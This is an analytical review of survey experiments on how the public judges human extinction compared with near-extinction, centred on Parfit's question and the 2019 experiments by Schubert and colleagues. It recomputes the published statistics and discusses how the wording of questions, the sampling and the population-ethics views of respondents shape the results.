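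Cremer and Kemp offer little evidence about the public's views. They cite a survey in which 23.6% of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism, and a 2007 survey of a transhumanist association in which 90% of the 760 respondents were men. Neither survey sampled the general public. For the public's views, they rely on the 2019 experiments and on later ones about population ethics, and they note that the answers depend heavily on how researchers frame the question. So we can't treat Cremer and Kemp as independent evidence that people put the victims first on purpose.

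Someone can also reject all three beliefs and still agree with Parfit. For example, a person who wants humans to stay human and dislikes adding up happiness may still care about the future of music or science, which is a reason to find extinction uniquely bad.

Cremer and Kemp argue that experts who dismiss the public's moral intuitions need strong arguments for doing so. By that standard, nobody should call the public's answer to Parfit's question an oversight without evidence that people would give it up. The reminder provides such evidence for some people, but not for the larger number who still chose the first difference.

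### Zebras and sterilization

Schubert and colleagues also suspected that people choose the first difference partly because they feel strongly for the victims. If so, weaker feelings should lead more people to choose the second difference. They wrote two versions of the question to test this.

In one version, the catastrophe kills 80% or 100% of the world's zebras. The researchers expected people to focus less on the immediate harm to animals. They picked zebras because losing them, unlike losing pigs or dogs, would probably have little effect on humans. In the other version, the catastrophe makes 80% or 100% of the world's people sterile without killing anyone. The table shows how many of those who gave the expected ranking found extinction uniquely bad.

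| Sample | Control | Zebras | Sterilization |
|---|---|---|---|
| British public | 50 of 213 (23%) | 98 of 221 (44%) | 97 of 208 (47%) |
| American public | 27 of 144 (19%) | 55 of 159 (35%) | 44 of 153 (29%) |

Three of the four increases are too large to attribute to chance. The exception is the 10-point rise for sterilization in the United States. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 6% of the time, just above the usual 5% cutoff. The true effect among such Americans could be close to zero or as large as 20 points, so this result doesn't confirm the British one or show that Americans are different.

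The zebra result is a problem for the simplest form of the oversight explanation. If people don't think about what comes after a catastrophe, they shouldn't do so for zebras either. But 44% of the British group chose the second difference for zebras without any reminder. Many people can evidently see that killing the last fifth of a species is especially bad, and something about human victims leads them to a different answer.

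People may put the victims first because they value those lives more, or because sympathy distracts them from the future. Schubert and colleagues give the second explanation, writing that people feel strongly for the victims and therefore focus on the immediate consequences. A defender of the public's answer would say that human deaths matter more than zebra deaths, so they should weigh more heavily against the loss of a future. Both explanations predict that more people will choose the second difference for zebras than for humans, so the experiment cannot show which is right.

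The zebra version may also have done more than weaken people's sympathy for the victims. People often value animals as species and humans as individuals. Few people mourn a zebra killed by a lion, but many would give money to save zebras from extinction. A participant might choose the second difference because the world would be poorer without zebras, a reason that may not apply to humans. In that case, weaker sympathy would explain only part of the increase.

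The sterilization version avoids this problem because it is still about humans. It resembles the case Sidgwick imagined, in which humanity ends without any killing. But it also has victims, the people who want children and can't have them, and there are four times as many of them in the first difference as in the second.

Universal sterility also harms the living in a way that 80% sterility does not. If a fifth of humanity can still have children, there will be young people to grow food and run hospitals when everyone else is old. If nobody can, the last generation will grow old with no one to do this work, knowing that everything it built will end. The philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns, whom Cremer and Kemp cite, argues that extinction is wrong because of the suffering and psychological trauma it could cause, not because it prevents millions or billions of births. There is little time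 for such trauma in the control version, where everyone dies at once, but everyone lives through it in the sterilization version. Participants could therefore choose the second difference in the sterilization version even if they care only about people who are alive now.

Even when nobody died, 53% of the British participants and 71% of the Americans chose the first difference. If the deaths were the only reason most participants chose it in the control version, removing them should have had a larger effect. Some participants may have thought of the misery of unwanted childlessness, and others may just have noticed that 80 is more than 20. Anyone who only compared the numbers would give the same answer about people, zebras or fertility, so their answer wouldn't be evidence of how much they value the victims.

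### Whether it is good to create happy people

Caviola and colleagues tested whether people think a new happy person makes the world better, as part of nine experiments with 5,776 participants altogether.

In one experiment, 157 Americans imagined a world of a million people whose lives contain equal amounts of happiness and suffering. They then rated how much better or worse adding one person would make the world, from 1 (much worse) to 7 (much better). Someone who holds the strict person-affecting view should answer 4 ("equally good") for an extremely happy person, but the average was 5.06. For an extremely unhappy person, the average was 3.08, about as far from the midpoint in the other direction.

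The balance between the two answers is surprising because many philosophers think it is bad to create a miserable person but merely neutral to create a happy one, a pair of beliefs known as *the asymmetry*. The participants as a group showed no sign of this asymmetry.

A second experiment, with 369 Americans, showed the same pattern. Participants rated adding an extremely happy person at 5.64 on average when the world was empty and 4.74 when it already held ten billion neutral people. The empty world is the better test because it contains nobody the new person could please or burden. The average answer to the similar question in Study 1 of the 2019 paper was closer to the midpoint, presumably because people were thinking of an ordinary happy person in the real world. So people seem to see some value in adding happy lives, but perhaps not much when those lives are ordinary and the world already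 has many people.

Evidence from a more familiar setting supports the same conclusion. Spears asked people about a couple deciding whether to have another child. According to Caviola and colleagues' summary, nearly 75% thought that the possibility of a life full of suffering and the possibility of a life full of happiness were both relevant. Only 15% held the strict asymmetry, the view that only the possible suffering is relevant. Spears did not ask how much each possibility matters, so many of the 75% may still have given the suffering more weight.

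Aaron (2022), in *Reply to Spears's 'The Asymmetry of Population Ethics'*, argues that confounding factors make this study invalid. Respondents who are asked about a family may think of the parents' joy instead of the child's. A published response, *Reply to Aaron*, points out that the asymmetry conflicts with several combinations of other well-supported principles. That conflict may be a reason to reject the asymmetry, but it is not evidence about whether the public rejects it. The empty-world experiment is more helpful here because it involves no parents.

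The Unjournal, which commissions public evaluations of research, asked two experts to review the experiments on adding people, and Reinstein summarizes their reports. Stijn Bruers, a reviewer who works on welfare economics and ethics, had only "weak confidence" in the finding that people see value in new happy lives. Bruers expects the answers to depend on which populations people can choose between, and thinks people might hold the asymmetry more strongly when it helps them avoid the Repugnant Conclusion.

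The other evaluator, who is anonymous, objected that participants who rejected the researchers' happiness scale had to drop out, though some may have had good reasons for rejecting it. This could matter in some of the nine experiments, but it is a minor worry for the two about adding a person, which lost only 5 of 162 and 33 of 402 participants for all reasons combined.

The anonymous evaluator raises a more serious objection, that an average of differing moral views may not match anyone's view. A score of 5.06 could come from a majority who think a new happy person clearly improves the world and a sizable minority who think it makes no difference. Many of those who choose the first difference in Parfit's question could belong to that minority. Reinstein looked for follow-up studies and found none, so the evidence comes from one team and from Americans recruited online.

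These experiments make it unlikely that most Americans hold the strict person-affecting view. They don't count against the moderate position, because participants could welcome a new happy person without giving up anything, such as an existing person's life.

### More people or happier people

If every additional happy life made the world better by the same amount, even a small chance of 10^16 future lives would outweigh the deaths of everyone now alive. The participants did not value additional lives this way.

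Caviola and colleagues asked 789 people to choose between civilizations that would last for millions of years and differ only in size. Participants who compared happy civilizations preferred 10,000 people to 1,000, with an average of 5.12 on a scale where 7 is a strong preference for the larger one. The average fell to 4.33 for ten million against one million, and to 3.71, a slight preference for the smaller civilization, for ten billion against one billion. The median answer for the ideal size of a happy civilization was 1.5 million. These answers may understate how much people value additional lives, because some participants still worried about crowding after being told to assume there would be none.

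Participants also cared a great deal about average happiness. In another experiment, they chose between 4,000 people at +60 on a happiness scale and 6,000 people at +40. The totals are equal, but participants clearly preferred the smaller, happier group (2.35, where 1 is the strongest preference for it). Only 47% recognized that the totals were equal. The anonymous evaluator took such errors as a sign that some answers might be random, but participants who did the arithmetic correctly showed the same preference.

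This concern for the average sometimes led people to judge particular cases in ways that conflicted with principles they accepted. They tended to prefer a world with 1,000 extremely miserable people and 1,000 slightly less miserable people to a world with only the 1,000 extremely miserable people. But when researchers asked the question in general terms, participants said that adding unhappy people is bad even if they are less unhappy than average.

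In *Making people happy or making happy people?*, Spears (2017) also found that people value both the number of people and the quality of their lives. In one study, respondents ranked populations of "10 billion" and "many more" people. The larger population was ranked higher by 46% of respondents when everyone had an excellent life, and by 35% when the lives were merely good. Some respondents' comments suggest that worries about overpopulation also affected their answers.

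Concern for average happiness could help explain the results of the 2019 experiments. Someone who cares mainly about the average has little reason to value a billion more years of lives like today's, because those lives would leave the average unchanged, whereas a utopia would raise it. Such a person could understand the reminder and still choose the first difference, then choose the second difference in the utopia version, without overlooking anything.

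When Caviola and colleagues asked for the ideal size of a civilization in which everyone is unhappy, the median answer was 100, not zero. The researchers suggest that some participants may want humanity to continue for its own sake. That would give them another reason to choose the second difference, but one that doesn't become stronger as the number of future people grows. A person could care a good deal about humanity continuing and still think that billions of deaths matter more.

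### People who expect little of the future

Someone could also share Parfit's values but choose the first difference because they don't expect much from the future. The typical participant in Study 1 expected a future much like the present, and those who expected a better one judged extinction to be worse. That judgment correlated more strongly with expectations about the future (0.51) than with general optimism (0.32), so its link with expectations probably reflects more than a cheerful temperament.

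How much a future like the present is worth depends on how good the present is, and people seem to set a high standard for a world. Caviola and colleagues asked what percentage of a population would have to be happy for it to be better that the world exists than that it does not. When happiness felt like falling in love and unhappiness like torture, the average answer was 76%. That average may be high only because torture is worse than love is good, but it was still 62% when the researchers described mild feelings and specified that the happiness and unhappiness were equally intense. However, 37% of participants, counting those who answered about individual lives instead of populations, said that 50% or 51% would be enough. A person with a high standard who thinks about war and poverty may conclude that the present world barely meets it, and that losing a future like the present would not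 be a great tragedy.

Bruers suspects that the wording raised people's standard. The researchers asked when a world becomes "overall positive", and people may want a comfortable margin before they call anything positive. If asked when a world becomes "overall negative", they might require an equally large majority of unhappy people. In that case, people weigh happiness and suffering equally, and these figures don't show that they view the present negatively.

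Modest expectations of the future are not enough to explain why people judge the first difference to be greater, however. Suppose someone holds the total view, thinks that most lives today are worth living and expects future lives to be about as good. Near-extinction prevents many births, because it leaves fewer parents, but only until the population recovers. From then on, each further generation adds only to the loss from extinction. Humanity took only about 120 years to grow from 1.5 billion people, the number who would survive, to its 2019 size. After a few centuries of ordinary lives, the second difference would be greater.

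To choose the first difference, this person would have to doubt that the survivors would recover, expect humanity to die out soon anyway, or think that life today is barely worth living. People who expect the future to be "about as good as the present" need not believe any of these things. Participants in Study 1 were also asked how bad extinction is, not which difference is greater, so we cannot conclude from its correlation that gloomier people choose the first difference. Researchers could test this by asking the same people Parfit's question, how long they expect humanity to last, and whether they think 20% of humanity could rebuild.

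### Doubts about helping future people

Uncertainty makes people less willing to help future people, even people who will exist whatever anyone decides. Law and three colleagues (2024) asked Americans to choose between saving someone alive today and saving someone in the distant future, with different chances of success. Participants discounted future lives fairly little for such long delays. On average, they treated a 50% chance of saving one person now as equal to a 58% chance of saving one person in 100 years, or a 66% chance of saving one in 100,000 years.

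In a separate study, participants chose between saving ten people in the future and saving one person now. If they had valued each future life as people did in the one-for-one study and multiplied by the number saved, a 6% chance of saving ten people in 100 years should have matched a 50% chance of saving one person now, but they required a 52% chance. Many probably just picked the option that was more likely to succeed. The averages leave out most participants, because only 154 of 489 people in the one-for-one study and 203 of 499 in the ten-for-one study had a clear switching point at every distance.

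The person-affecting view counts everyone who will exist, so someone who holds it has no reason to give those in the future less weight than people alive today. Participants gave them less weight anyway, and they gave ten future lives hardly more weight than one. Some people who choose the first difference in Parfit's question may therefore be discounting distant people, or ignoring how many there are, rather than expressing a belief that people who never exist lose nothing.

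Law and colleagues also tested whether greater certainty makes people care more about the future. They told participants that experts were either 10% or 90% certain that action today can reduce future risks. In a study of 960 people, which also had a 50% group, the level of certainty had no clear effect on concern for future generations. In a study of 1,803 people, the 90% group showed more concern, but the differences were small, between an eighth and a quarter of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely answers vary).

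This kind of doubt is about whether our efforts will succeed, but Parfit's question doesn't involve trying to achieve anything. The relevant doubt for his question is whether the survivors of near-extinction would recover and go on to a long future, and the reminder was only that they could.

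## The view that the question shapes the answer

The first two explanations treat a person's answer to the three-outcome question as a sign of what they value, or would value if they thought harder. On a third view, the answer is weaker evidence of their values, because the question records only which of two gaps they judge greater and leaves them to decide what happens after the catastrophe. If that is right, the experiments show more about how people respond to certain wordings than about how bad they think extinction is.

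### What it takes to choose the second difference

Suppose that N people are alive, and that someone thinks losing humanity's future is as bad as L further deaths. (For a person who cares only about the deaths, L is zero.) Near-extinction kills 0.8N people, so the first difference is 0.8N. Extinction also kills the remaining 0.2N and takes away the future, so the second difference is 0.2N + L. The second is greater only if

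0.2N + L > 0.8N, which means L > 0.6N.

If a catastrophe kills 80% of the 8 billion people alive, the difference between near-extinction and extinction is greater than the difference between no catastrophe and near-extinction only if losing the future is worse than 4.8 billion deaths. Parfit's version, in which 99% die, raises that threshold. If N is the number of people alive and L is the badness of losing the future, measured in deaths, then the difference between no catastrophe and near-extinction is 0.99N, and the difference between near-extinction and extinction is 0.01N + L. The second is greater only if L is more than 0.98N, or about 7.8 billion deaths.

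Someone might think that losing the future is as bad as killing half of the people alive, so that L is 0.5N. Their first difference is 0.8N and their second is 0.7N, so they choose the first, and the researchers count them among those who do not find extinction uniquely bad. But they think extinction is nearly twice as bad as near-extinction, because the total is 1.5N for extinction and 0.8N for near-extinction.

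The second difference is greater exactly when extinction is more than twice as bad as near-extinction. Someone who counts only deaths thinks extinction is 1.25 times as bad, and gives the same answer as someone who thinks it is nearly twice as bad. Someone who thinks it is 2.1 times as bad gives the same answer as someone who counts each of Bostrom's 10^16 future lives as equal to a death, a view that exceeds the threshold about two million times over.

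Some descriptions of the results go beyond this. Schubert and colleagues write in their discussion that people "find near-extinction almost as bad as extinction", but someone who thinks extinction is 1.9 times as bad as near-extinction would also choose the first difference. Warren describes those who chose the second difference as agreeing that extinction is "a far worse outcome than any other", but someone who thinks it is 2.1 times as bad would choose the second difference too. These two people would give different answers even though they nearly agree about how much worse extinction is.

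The 2019 paper also suggests that its main result could partly explain why societies spend so little on preventing extinction, but this is doubtful. Even if L is zero, a 1% chance of extinction amounts to 80 million expected deaths in a world of 8 billion people. Anyone who took that number seriously would want to spend a great deal, whichever difference they thought was greater.

The threshold also limits what we can learn from a change in the percentages. With the reminder, British participants who gave the expected ranking split almost evenly. If they weighed the outcomes in this way, the median participant put the lost future at about 0.6N, or 4.6 billion deaths at the time. In the control version the median participant put it lower, anywhere from zero to 0.59N. So the reminder may have changed the median participant's view a lot or very little.

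Researchers could find out roughly how L varies from person to person by giving different groups different death tolls for the middle outcome. If a share d of humanity dies in that outcome, the threshold is (2d − 1)N, which is zero at 50%, 0.2N at 60% and 0.6N at 80%. All five versions in the main studies used 80%.

### Doubts about recovery

The calculation so far assumes that near-extinction leaves the future intact. Now suppose that the survivors fail to recover with probability r, and that humanity then loses the same future as in extinction. The expected cost of near-extinction becomes 0.8N + rL, while extinction still costs N + L. The first difference is now 0.8N + rL and the second is 0.2N + (1 − r)L, so the second is greater only if

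(1 − 2r)L > 0.6N.

The table shows how bad the lost future must be, in a world of 8 billion people, for the second difference to be greater.

| Chance that survivors fail to recover (r) | The lost future must be worse than |
|---|---|
| 0 | 4.8 billion deaths |
| 10% | 6 billion deaths |
| 25% | 9.6 billion deaths |
| 40% | 24 billion deaths |
| 50% or more | no value is high enough |

When r is one half or more, near-extinction destroys at least half of the future's expected value. A utilitarian who expects 10^16 happy lives should then choose the first difference, and so should someone who gives those lives no weight. The measure gives the same result for both people, even though they disagree about almost everything that matters in Parfit's argument.

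In the 2018 talk, Schubert said that experts also worry that civilization would not recover from a collapse caused by, for example, a nuclear war. Humanity can also survive a collapse without recovering. An analysis posted on a forum for effective altruists, *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction (within decades)?*, separates three possible results of a collapse: extinction, indefinite technological stagnation, and a dystopia from which humanity cannot escape. Someone who expects the survivors' descendants to remain subsistence farmers forever thinks near-extinction would destroy some but not all of the future's value. For that person, r can stand for the share destroyed.

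The survivors' hardship also raises the threshold. If it is as bad as H further deaths, it adds H to the first difference and subtracts H from the second, so even with certain recovery the threshold rises by 2H, to 0.6N + 2H. For example, if a participant thinks the hardship of each of the 1.6 billion survivors is a quarter as bad as a death, the lost future has to be worse than 5.6 billion deaths instead of 4.8 billion.

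Only the utopia version removed doubt about recovery, by stating that humanity "eventually recovers to its original size". The control version gave no information about what follows the catastrophe. The reminder told participants that survival "leaves open the possibility of recovery", which would be true even if recovery had a 90% chance of failing. A participant could therefore accept the reminder, care a great deal about the future, and still reasonably choose the first difference. This makes the remaining first-difference answers weaker evidence that participants chose to put the victims first.

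The zebra and sterilization versions didn't mention recovery either, but they probably made it seem more likely. If a catastrophe kills 80% of zebras, there are still people to protect and breed the rest. If it makes 80% of people sterile, every farm and hospital still has its staff, at least for a few decades. Participants who realized this had more reason to choose the second difference, even if they felt just as strongly for the victims. Part of the increase that the researchers attribute to weaker feelings may therefore come from greater confidence in recovery.

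In Study 3, the researchers did ask some questions that specified that humanity would recover. The participants, all devoted to reducing existential risk, compared a painless extinction with a catastrophe that kills half of humanity, followed by recovery and a very long future. They rated which one they would want to prevent, which political party they would support, and what government leaders ought to do. This format would be useful with the general public, though not with a death toll of 50%, because a person who counts only deaths would also choose to prevent extinction, which kills twice as many people.

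### The participants left out

The published percentages cover only people who ranked no catastrophe as best and extinction as worst. The next table also includes people who did not, and it counts people as finding extinction uniquely bad only if they chose the second difference.

| Version | Britain, expected ranking only | Britain, everyone | United States, expected ranking only | United States, everyone |
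|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 23% | 50 of 257 (19%) | 19% | 27 of 164 (16%) |
| Zebras | 44% | 98 of 246 (40%) | 35% | 55 of 172 (32%) |
| Sterilization | 47% | 97 of 252 (38%) | 29% | 44 of 167 (26%) |
| Reminder | 50% | 97 of 248 (39%) | 39% | 58 of 177 (33%) |
| Utopia | 77% | 165 of 248 (67%) | 67% | 105 of 175 (60%) |

The control result and the utopia majority still hold, but the British reminder result changes. Of everyone who read the reminder, 39% chose the second difference, 39% chose the first and 22% gave another ranking, so the share choosing the second falls from half to about two in five. In Britain, the results for the zebra, sterilization and reminder versions also become nearly identical, at 38% to 40%.

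Neither way of counting is simply correct. Someone who deliberately ranks extinction as better than near-extinction disagrees with Parfit and arguably belongs in the total, but a random click isn't evidence of anyone's view. In the British control group, 17% gave another ranking. Coleman and colleagues found that fewer than 10% of participants called extinction good, so a wish for extinction probably doesn't explain all of these rankings.

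Removing people by ranking can also make the five groups less comparable. Random assignment made them comparable at first, but participants ranked the outcomes after reading their version, so the version could affect who was removed. In Britain, the share removed ranged from 10% for zebras to 22% for the reminder, and differences that large would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. If the reminder led some people who would have chosen the first difference to rank the outcomes in an unexpected order, removing them would raise the percentage choosing the second, even if the reminder had persuaded nobody that the second was greater.

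In the worst case for this result, everyone removed from the control group would have chosen the second difference, and nobody removed from the reminder group would have. The British shares choosing it would then be 37% (94 of 257) in the control group and 39% (97 of 248) in the reminder group. In the United States they would be 29% (47 of 164) and 33% (58 of 177). The reminder group would still be ahead in both countries, though by margins that could easily be due to chance. Since this assumption is extremely unfavorable, the removals probably distorted the size of the effect without creating it.

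### Errors in the printed statistics

Some of the printed statistics don't match the printed counts. Most of the errors are in chi-square values, which measure how far the counts in two groups depart from what we would expect if the groups did not differ. A larger value means that chance is a less plausible explanation for the difference between the groups.

For the British comparison of the zebra and control groups, the paper prints a chi-squared statistic of 8.82, which is the value for the American zebra comparison. In the two British groups together, 148 of 434 people (34%) chose the second difference. If the change to zebras had no effect, we would expect about 75 of the 221 people in the zebra group and 73 of the 213 in the control group to choose it. The actual numbers were 98 and 50, each about 22.6 away from the expected count. The usual correction for small tables subtracts 0.5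 from that gap. Squaring the result, dividing it by each of the four expected counts (two for each answer) and adding the four quotients gives 20.1 for the British comparison.

| British comparison | Printed chi-square | Chi-square from the counts |
|---|---|---|
| Zebras and control | 8.82 | 20.10 |
| Reminder and control | 29.90 | 30.30 |
| Utopia and control | 30.30 | 119.33 |
| Utopia and reminder | 29.90 | 29.90 |

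These look like copying mistakes. The value printed for utopia versus control belongs to the reminder versus control, and the value printed for the reminder versus control belongs to utopia versus the reminder. The same calculation reproduces the other eight chi-square values in the paper.

The remaining error concerns the Cognitive Reflection Test. For the British sample, the paper reports a coefficient of 0.15 and an odds ratio of 1.6. The odds ratio is the number by which each extra point on the test multiplies the odds of finding extinction uniquely bad, and it equals e (about 2.718) raised to the power of the coefficient. A coefficient of 0.15 gives about 1.16, so the printed ratio is probably missing a digit. (The paper labels the coefficient "Exp(B)", another name for the odds ratio, but an odds ratio of 0.15 would mean that reflective people were much less likely to give this answer.)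 The American figures are consistent, since a coefficient of 0.21 gives about 1.2.

The missing digit changes how strongly reflection appears to be linked to Parfit's answer. Suppose that 25% of people who fail all three puzzles find extinction uniquely bad. With a ratio of 1.16, about 34% of people who solve all three would agree, compared with about 58% with a ratio of 1.6.

The chi-square errors understate the effects of the different versions, and the odds ratio overstates the link with reflection. None of these errors changes which British comparisons are statistically significant. The abstract also gives a total of 2,507 participants for the public and student samples, but the studies add up to 2,485.

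### Only two possible answers

Participants who compared the differences had to choose one. They could not answer that the two were equal, that they had no idea, or that deaths and a lost future cannot be measured on the same scale.

When surveys on related subjects allow a neutral answer, many people give it. In *The long term future*, the survey of college-educated Americans, 125 of 403 respondents (31%) were indifferent between the civilization with a billion people in each generation and the one with ten billion. *Trolleys, crashes, and perception*, a survey about whom a self-driving car should spare in a crash, added a "no preference" option to dilemmas that an earlier experiment had posed as two-way choices. Respondents chose it in nearly one in five scenarios. The researchers found nothing in the scenarios themselves that explained when people had no preference.

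If three in ten British participants had no real opinion and picked at random, they would account for about 15 of the 23 percentage points for the second difference in the control version. About 8% of participants would then have sincerely held Parfit's view, and about 62% the opposite view. Random answers would make Parfit's prediction look less accurate than it was.

Random answers are a bigger problem for the reminder version, because they pull a result toward 50%, which is what the British group gave. The extra sentences may have confused people, and many of them may have guessed. The question is confusing enough to make this possible. Participants had to judge how much "better" one outcome is than another and then which difference is greater "in terms of badness", and the paper describes an attention check but no check that they understood the comparison.

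But guessing cannot explain the utopia result. Guessing can raise a minority share to at most 50%, and the utopia version, which had the longest text, raised the share to 77% in Britain, 67% in the United States and 77% at Oxford. Some people who read the reminder probably did guess, but participants could evidently follow a longer text and answer accordingly.

### Online samples

People who join Prolific or Mechanical Turk choose to answer surveys for money, and they differ from the rest of the public in ways that researchers can only partly correct for. The British sample was also nearly two-thirds male, which might matter because men and women answered some questions in *The long term future* differently. Women agreed somewhat more that people in the distant future matter as much as people today (5.97 out of 7, against 5.61 for men). Men were more persuaded by an argument for larger populations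 and for spreading beyond the solar system (4.60, against 3.95 for women). It is hard to guess from these results how a more balanced sample would have changed the findings.

An even balance of men and women could not have changed the result much, though. If the British control group had the same mix as the whole sample and none of its women chose the second difference, about 36% of its men must have, and an evenly balanced group would have come out at 18%. If half of the women chose it, only 9% of the men did, and a balanced group would have come out just under 30%. Parfit's prediction holds in both cases. The American sample, which was almost evenly balanced, gave a similar result.

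The possible size of other biases is harder to estimate. Participants probably answered within a minute or two and had nothing at stake. Researchers can't learn by adjusting for age or sex how the same people would answer after arguing about the question with friends for an evening.

### How unstable the judgments are

In the blog post about the study, Schubert concludes that the public's views on the badness of extinction "may be relatively unstable". Schubert points out that small changes in wording affect answers throughout psychology, but suspects the effects are especially large here, partly because the questions are so difficult and most people have hardly thought about them.

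This view seems right, but the experiments are weaker evidence of instability than they appear. Each participant answered only one version, so nobody changed their mind during the study. Someone with firm views can also judge zebras differently from humans, or a certain utopia differently from an uncertain future, so different answers to those questions don't show instability. Only the reminder left the outcomes unchanged, so its effect is the best measure of instability. That effect was still large, at 27 percentage points in Britain and 21 in the United States.

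*The long term future* shows how much wording can matter even when the same people answer every question. Respondents strongly agreed that we should do more to help future generations (an average of 6.03 out of 7). When they were asked whether they would accept taxes five percentage points higher to benefit only future generations, the average fell to 4.25, close to neutral. Both answers may be sincere, but quoting only one would misrepresent what these people think.

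Defenders of the 2019 experiments can reply that the results are too consistent for the answers to merely reflect the wording. In all three samples of people with no special interest in the subject, most of those given the control version chose the first difference. All four altered versions raised the share choosing the second difference in both Britain and the United States, as the researchers had predicted, and seven of those eight increases are unlikely to be due to chance. The five supplementary studies add little to this reply, because the paper's main text covers them in one sentence and gives no figures.

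The algebra also supports the reply. If participants give each victim less weight, as the researchers expected with zebras and sterilization, the threshold falls and more participants should choose the second difference. The reminder should raise L for anyone who had forgotten the future. The utopia version should raise L further and reduce r to zero, so it should have the largest effect, and it did in both countries. People who had no view, or who were only comparing 80 with 20, would not have produced this pattern.

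The forced choice is the right test of Parfit's prediction. He predicted which difference most people would call greater, and participants in the control version answered almost exactly that question. The forced choice is much less suited to showing how bad people think extinction is, or how many would agree with Parfit if they were sure that the survivors would rebuild a world like today's.

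## Later studies in the United States, China and other countries

Nobody appears to have published an independent replication of the three-outcome question, at least in English. Schubert and colleagues ran the American and Oxford replications themselves. So the published direct evidence for Parfit's claim about "most people" seems to come from one team's studies in Britain and the United States, both rich, English-speaking countries.

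The Unjournal considered commissioning an outside evaluation of the 2019 paper but set it aside after an internal vote. The staff member who explained the reasoning had doubts about the online samples and asked what the study was for. The study might help governments learn what people want, or help campaigners learn how to persuade people to support work to prevent extinction. Either purpose would require knowing what people want done about extinction as well as how bad they think it is.

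Coleman and colleagues asked about both. They ran five studies with 2,147 people in total. Their work is the closest follow-up to the 2019 paper, but it isn't independent, because Caviola was on both teams.

| Study | Country and date | Participants | Main subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | United States, July 2022 | 185 | Badness, likelihood, reasons, spending |
| 1b | China, February 2023 | 143 | Badness and likelihood |
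| 2 | United States, March 2024 | 251 | Badness, likelihood, ranking against other issues |
| 3 | United States, January 2023 | 1,000 | Effect of first considering the loss of a city |
| 4 | United States, March 2023 | 568 | Effect of training in expected value |

### How bad people think extinction would be

In Studies 1a, 1b and 2, participants said whether human extinction in the next 100 years would be good, bad or neither.

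| Sample | Bad | Neither | Good |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 2022 | 68.6% | 24.9% | 6.5% |
| China, 2023 | 69.9% | 21.0% | 9.1% |
| United States, 2024 | 66.1% | 27.1% | 6.8% |

The shares of people who answered "bad" are 8 to 12 points lower than the 78% in the 2019 paper. The added "neither" option probably explains much of the drop, because people who leaned only slightly toward "bad" had no neutral answer to choose in 2019. The figures would match if about two in five of the people who chose "neither" would have answered "bad" without that option.

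The 2024 survey offers some evidence that many would have. In the three-way question, 166 of the 251 people called extinction bad. The same 251 people then rated how bad it would be from 1 (not bad at all) to 7 (extremely bad), and 185 gave a rating above the midpoint. So at least 19 people who had not called extinction bad rated it above the midpoint, though the wording "how bad would it be" may have nudged them. The average rating was 5.56, almost the same as the 5.61 in 2019, although the ends of the two scales had different labels. Americans' views of extinction probably changed little between the two studies.

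The Chinese and American answers are also very close, but with samples this small, the true difference could be about ten percentage points in either direction.

The Americans' main reasons for calling extinction bad were lost progress, the duty to future generations and the pain of the dying. Participants were about evenly split on whether extinction would be sudden or gradual, but most pictured a catastrophe that kills everyone and causes great suffering. People in these surveys who call extinction bad are therefore usually judging a horrible event as well as the end of humanity.

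Participants thought a painful extinction would be worse than a painless one, but on average they judged the painless one to be bad too. This suggests that people don't object only to the suffering. They may still be objecting to the deaths rather than to the lost future, because a painless extinction can cut short every life on Earth. The case Sidgwick imagined, in which everyone chooses not to have children, would separate these two objections better.

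People may also want humanity to last for reasons largely unrelated to how many happy lives it contains. *Preferences for the long-term continuation of humanity*, a poster abstract by Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, compares a humanity with one million people living at a time for 300,000 years to one with a billion living at a time for 300 years. The total number of people and their happiness are the same in both cases, so someone who simply adds up well-being should be indifferent. Participants preferred the longer history.

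The researchers take this as a sign that people value humanity's continued existence in itself. Crowding is another possible explanation, since the longer-lasting humanity is also much smaller at any given time. That is unavoidable when the total number of people is fixed, but researchers could test the explanation by using much smaller numbers, at which people in the earlier experiments preferred the larger civilization. If participants still chose 1,000 people at a time for the sake of a longer history, crowding could hardly be the reason.

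### How likely people think extinction is

The median American participant put the chance of human extinction this century at 5% in both 2022 and 2024. The median Chinese participant put it at 15%. Coleman and colleagues had expected lower estimates in China, reasoning that collectivist societies may worry less about technology and tend to be more optimistic about the future. The Chinese estimates were not clearly lower, but they may not be higher either, since the difference between the countries could be due to chance. About three-quarters of each sample put the chance at 1% or more.

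The American median is close to the 6% that 80 specialists in extinction risk gave in a survey Coleman and colleagues cite. This does not mean that the public has worked out the risk, since some people gave very high figures, which raised the American averages to 20% and 15%. The question's wording probably matters too. The question in Study 4 listed nuclear war, an asteroid impact, advanced AI and an engineered pandemic as examples, and the median among untrained participants was 12%. Reading the list may have made extinction easier to imagine. Coleman and colleagues also mention an earlier study in which only 3.1% of participants gave a time frame of 100 years or less for extinction.

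These estimates may also be out of date. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of American liberals concerned about this outcome rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, while the share of conservatives stayed about the same (45% and 44%).

Coleman and colleagues then asked how likely extinction would have to be this century for preventing it to be the highest priority of governments and society. The median answer was 30% in the United States and 40% in China, again with no clear difference between the countries. 71% of the American and 64% of the Chinese participants gave a figure higher than their own estimate of the chance of extinction, so by their own figures it was not likely enough for preventing it to be the highest priority.

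A requirement of 30% is very demanding, since a 30% chance of extinction amounts to 2.4 billion expected deaths even without counting future lives. Few participants can have done this calculation. Some may have taken "the very highest priority" to mean that everything else stops, as in a war, and others may just have picked a number that sounded serious.

The answers were not very consistent, either. When Coleman and colleagues asked the 2022 American sample directly whether reducing the risk of extinction should be the very highest priority, 62.7% agreed. But 71.4% of the same people gave figures implying that it should not be, so at least a third of the sample must have given both answers. It is easy to agree with such a statement when the question doesn't mention any competing priorities.

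### Extinction compared with other problems

In the 2024 survey, 251 Americans ranked eight issues by how important it is for society to prioritize them. Extinction came sixth.

| Issue | Average rank (1 = most important) |
|---|---|
| Improving health care | 2.63 |
| Reducing poverty | 2.84 |
| Improving education | 3.45 |
| Reducing homelessness | 4.18 |
| Improving law and order | 5.05 |
| Reducing risks of human extinction | 5.32 |
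| Improving transportation | 5.86 |
| Reducing risks of car crashes | 6.67 |

Participants disagreed sharply about how to rank extinction. The standard deviation of its rank was 2.73, the largest for any of the eight issues. It would have been about 2.29 if equal numbers of people had put extinction in each of the eight places, so many participants must have put it at or near the top and many others at or near the bottom. Its overall position, sixth of eight, therefore poorly describes what a typical person thinks.

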